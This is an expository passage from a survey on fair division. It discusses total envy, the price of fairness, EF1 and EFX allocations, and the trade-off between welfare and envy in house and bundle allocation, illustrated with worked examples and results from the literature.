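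Minimising total envy among allocations with the highest egalitarian welfare is NP-hard. When all values are 0 or 1 and there aren't enough wanted houses for everyone, at least one agent gets a house worth 0 to them in every allocation that houses everybody. Adding 1 to every value keeps the differences the same, so envy does not change. The worst-off agent now gets exactly 1 in each of these allocations, so they all have the highest egalitarian welfare and the requirement excludes none of them. The problem is therefore as hard as minimising total envy with spare houses, which is NP-hard even for values of 0 and 1. The utilitarian requirement helps because it forces wanted houses to be occupied, which the egalitarian requirement does not do.

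Hosseini, Kumar and Roy also compared the objectives on 6,000 random instances with five agents and 5, 8 or 10 houses. They varied the probability that an agent wants a given house from 0.1 to 1. When agents valued each house at 0 or 1 and there were spare houses, total envy almost vanished once this probability was above about 0.3, because every agent could usually get a house they wanted. With five houses, total envy was about the same whether or not the allocation had to maximise welfare.

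When agents placed different values on the houses they wanted, some envy remained even with many houses. Welfare-maximising allocations then had noticeably more welfare than those that minimised envy, which often left popular houses empty. Minimising the number of envious agents led to more total envy than choosing the welfare-maximising allocation with the least envy. Someone who cares about total envy may therefore do better to maximise welfare first than to minimise the number of envious agents. However, the instances were very small, and each agent's values came from a narrow range because a range of 1 to 100 had made the results too noisy.

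### The price of minimising envy

The price of fairness is the worst-case ratio between the highest possible welfare and the welfare of an allocation chosen for fairness. Madathil and colleagues studied it for house allocation in which each agent values each house at 0 or 1, so total envy equals the number of envious pairs.

In their simplest example, $n$ agents choose from $2n-1$ houses, and all of them want the same $n-1$ houses. With ten agents, there are nine wanted houses and ten unwanted ones. If $k$ of the wanted houses are occupied, welfare is $k$, and each of the other $10-k$ agents envies $k$ people, so total envy is $k(10-k)$. The highest welfare is 9, and total envy is then also 9, because one agent envies everybody else. Avoiding envy entirely requires leaving all nine wanted houses empty, which reduces welfare to zero, so the ratio of the highest welfare to the envy-free welfare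 is infinite. Under the weighted objective, leaving the wanted houses empty is better than filling them only if $\lambda$ is above 1.

Madathil and colleagues show that the price is at most $n$ if every house has at least one agent who wants it. Welfare can't exceed $n$, and an allocation that minimises envy has a welfare of at least 1. If its welfare were zero, some agent would want a house whose occupant did not want it. Swapping their houses would satisfy her without making anyone else envious.

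The price can still grow in proportion to the number of agents, even if every agent wants the same number of houses. A variant of their example has 100 agents and three groups of 97 houses. Agent 1 wants the first group, agent 2 wants the second, and the other 98 agents want the third. If anybody gets a house in the third group, at least one of the 98 agents doesn't and is envious. An envy-free allocation therefore leaves that group empty and has a welfare of 2. Filling it would give a welfare of 99, with one envious agent.

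When there are as many houses as agents and every value is 0 or 1, the price is 1, so minimising total envy does not reduce welfare. Every house is occupied, so an agent who doesn't get a house she wants envies the occupant of every house she does want, however the other agents are arranged. If more agents can be satisfied, a chain of moves can satisfy one more while keeping every satisfied agent satisfied, and this always reduces total envy. An allocation with the least total envy therefore satisfies as many agents as possible.

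Madathil and colleagues find a single allocation that maximises welfare and minimises all three of their measures of envy. They consider the agents in order, starting with those who want the most houses, and accept each agent they can satisfy while still satisfying everyone already accepted. The agents who miss out are then those who want few houses and so envy few people.

Hosseini, Kumar and Roy state a similar result for arbitrary values. According to them, when there are no more houses than agents, an allocation with the least envy among those with the highest welfare also has the least total envy overall, once any remaining houses are handed out. A small example contradicts this:

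| | Value of $h_1$ | Value of $h_2$ | Value of $h_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The highest welfare is 111, with $h_1$ going to agent 2 and $h_2$ to agent 3. Agent 1 then envies each of them by 10, for a total envy of 20. If agents 1 and 2 swap houses, welfare falls to 110, but total envy falls to 11, because the only remaining envy is agent 2's envy of agent 1. So maximising welfare can conflict with minimising total envy even when every house is occupied. Hosseini, Kumar and Roy's conclusion about complexity still holds, because the least total envy can be found directly with a minimum-cost matching.

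The worst cases may also be unusual. Hosseini, Roy and Sethia ran simulations with six agents and 11 houses, in which the agents' preferences depended on how far each house was from some point along a street. Minimising the number of envious agents reduced welfare by only an insignificant amount.

### Bundles of goods

With bundles, the loss can be close to the limit of $1/n$ for complete envy-free allocations. In an example from Narayan, Suzuki and Vetta (2021), in *Two Birds With One Stone*, one agent values each of $m$ goods at 1, and the other $n-1$ agents value each good at only $\sqrt{b/m}$. The highest welfare is $m$, with everything going to the first agent. If nobody may envy anybody else by more than $b$, welfare is at most a fraction

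$$2\sqrt{\frac{b}{m}} + \frac{1}{n}$$

of this maximum. With 10 agents, 10,000 goods and $b = 1$, the fraction is 12%. Since total envy is at least as large as maximum envy, the same bound applies when total envy is at most $b$.

In this case we can work out the whole frontier between total envy and welfare. Each of the other nine agents values a good at 0.01. If the first agent gets everything, welfare is 10,000 and each of the others envies her by 100, so total envy is 900. If all ten get 1,000 goods each, there is no envy and welfare is 1,090. Between these two allocations, as long as the other nine have equal shares, removing one unit of envy lowers welfare by 9.9 units. Someone who would give up at most five units of welfare to remove one unit of envy should therefore let the first agent have everything.

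This conclusion depends on the units of value. If we normalise the valuations, all ten agents have the same values and the conflict disappears. Most work on the price of fairness does normalise, but Narayan and colleagues object that this leaves out the most serious conflicts, which arise when some people get far more value from the goods than others. Side payments can reconcile efficiency with envy-freeness, but they may have to be large. Narayan and colleagues prove that with 10 agents and 10,000 goods worth at most 1 each, achieving half of the highest welfare without envy can require payments that add up to at least 400, counting both what agents pay and what they receive.

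Most recent work on bundles chooses a weakened test of fairness and looks for the highest welfare among the allocations that pass. One such test is EF1. A stricter one is envy-freeness up to any good (EFX), where removing any good from the envied bundle, and not just one particular good, must end the envy. Among the prices collected and proved by Bu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Maximizing Social Welfare within Fair Allocations*, are the following:

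| Test | Two agents, normalised | $n$ agents, normalised | $n$ agents, not normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| EF1 | between 1.14 and 1.16 | order of $\sqrt{n}$ | $n$ |
| EFX | 1.5 | order of $\sqrt{n}$ | order of $n$ |

EF1 limits one person's envy of another to the value of one good. If goods are worth at most 1, every EF1 allocation therefore satisfies the cap $b = 1$, so the 12% bound also applies to EF1. The welfare loss is much smaller when values are normalised, because no single person can then account for nearly all the welfare.

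Finding the EF1 allocation with the highest welfare is NP-hard even for two agents, although Bu and colleagues give an FPTAS for that case. For many agents with normalised values, they prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can get within a factor of $n^{1/3-\varepsilon}$ of the highest welfare unless P = NP. According to the survey *Fair Allocation of goods and chores* (2023), a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether any allocation with the highest welfare overall satisfies EF1 when there are two agents.

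Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing social welfare among EF1 allocations*, found a better guarantee for cases where the agents have only two different valuations among them, as individual and business investors might. If values are normalised, their algorithm achieves at least half of the highest welfare, however many agents there are. It sorts the goods by the ratio of the first group's value to the second group's. At each step, the poorest member of the first group takes the next good from the front of the list if the poorest member of the second group does not envy them. Otherwise, the second group's poorest member takes the next good from the back.

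Each group values all the goods together at 1, so welfare can't exceed 2. The algorithm guarantees welfare of at least 1, which gives the factor of 2. It gives the front of the list to the first group and the back to the second. If the first group values the front at least as much as the second group does, welfare is at least the second group's value for all the goods, which is 1. Otherwise, the ratio has fallen below 1 before the back of the list begins, so the second group values the back more than the first group does, and welfare is again at least 1.

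The envy-cycle algorithm is not designed to maximise welfare, and its results can be very inefficient. *Optimizing the Envy Cycle Elimination Algorithm* (2026) shows that the highest possible welfare can be at least $n^2 - n + 1$ times the welfare the algorithm achieves, or 91 times for ten agents. An improved variant reduces this worst-case ratio to 12.

The choice of welfare measure matters for bundles as it does for houses. *The Cost of EFX* (2026) considers cases with only slightly more goods than agents, using a family of welfare measures with a parameter $p$. Utilitarian welfare has $p = 1$, the product of utilities corresponds to $p = 0$, and egalitarian welfare is the limit as $p$ approaches $-\infty$. The complexity of combining EFX with high welfare differs sharply between $p > 0$, which includes utilitarian welfare, and $p \le 0$, which includes the other two.

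### Reducing envy by wasting goods

A common objection to minimising envy is that it can leave good items unused. Kim and Lou both value three houses at 5, 3 and 3. They avoid envy only if the best house stays empty, although either could move into it without taking anything away from the other.

Total envy rewards this kind of waste because of the cut-off at zero. Under the signed sum, discarding a good $g$ that agent $i$ holds changes the result by

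$$n\,v_i(g) - \sum_j v_j(g).$$

Discarding a good lowers the signed sum only if its owner values it less than people do on average. This can't happen when the owner is the person who values it most. Discarding the good can still lower total envy in that case, because total envy includes the reduced envy of those who wanted the good but leaves out the reduction in the owner's lead.

Ruling out waste completely can create a lot of envy for little gain in welfare. Bredereck and colleagues give the example of a spare laptop. With 100 employees, handing it out raises welfare by 1 and total envy by 99. A weighted objective leaves the laptop unused as soon as $\lambda$ is above 1/99, but in the case with nine popular houses, it leaves all nine empty only if $\lambda$ is above 1.

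Another remedy is to allow waste only if welfare stays at or above a minimum level. Bredereck and colleagues study whether an envy-free partial allocation can have a utilitarian welfare of at least $t$. With values of 0 and 1, the problem is NP-hard but fixed-parameter tractable in $t$. The problem is easier if every agent must instead get at least $t$ goods she wants. If such an allocation exists, we can take away everything except $t$ wanted goods per agent. Nobody is then envious, because nobody has more than $t$ goods. A matching algorithm that treats each agent as $t$ copies can therefore solve this version in polynomial time. With three possible values instead of two, all of these problems are NP-hard even for $t = 1$.

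Another way to forbid waste is to require Pareto optimality. Hosseini, Roy and Sethia show that this is easy to check for houses with strict rankings, because an allocation is Pareto-optimal exactly when there is no envy cycle and every house that somebody prefers to her own is occupied. For preferences along a street, they also give a polynomial-time test of whether a Pareto-optimal allocation can have the fewest possible envious agents.

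Requiring Pareto optimality can be expensive when an institution compensates people for envy. *Online House Allocation with Subsidy* (2026) shows that with just one spare house, every Pareto-optimal allocation may need a subsidy arbitrarily many times larger than the minimum, even if everyone values the houses identically. For example, Kim and Lou need no subsidy if the best house stays empty, but if one of them gets it, the other needs a payment of 2.

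Leaving goods unallocated can allow higher welfare under some weakened tests of fairness, such as EFX, but Bu and colleagues point out that it is never necessary under EF1. Starting from any partial EF1 allocation, the envy-cycle algorithm can allocate the remaining goods without making anyone worse off or violating EF1. For EFX, they construct an instance in which a partial allocation has higher welfare than every complete EFX allocation, because leaving some goods unused makes it possible to divide the others more efficiently.

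Kim can still complain that an empty house does nobody any good. Envy need not involve resentment, so moving Kim into the house might not make Lou unhappy. The case for leaving it empty has to be that Kim and Lou have equal claims and an institution should not favour one of them. That is a plausible reason for a housing office to accept a small loss of welfare, but a weak one for leaving nine good houses empty while ten people live in houses they don't want.
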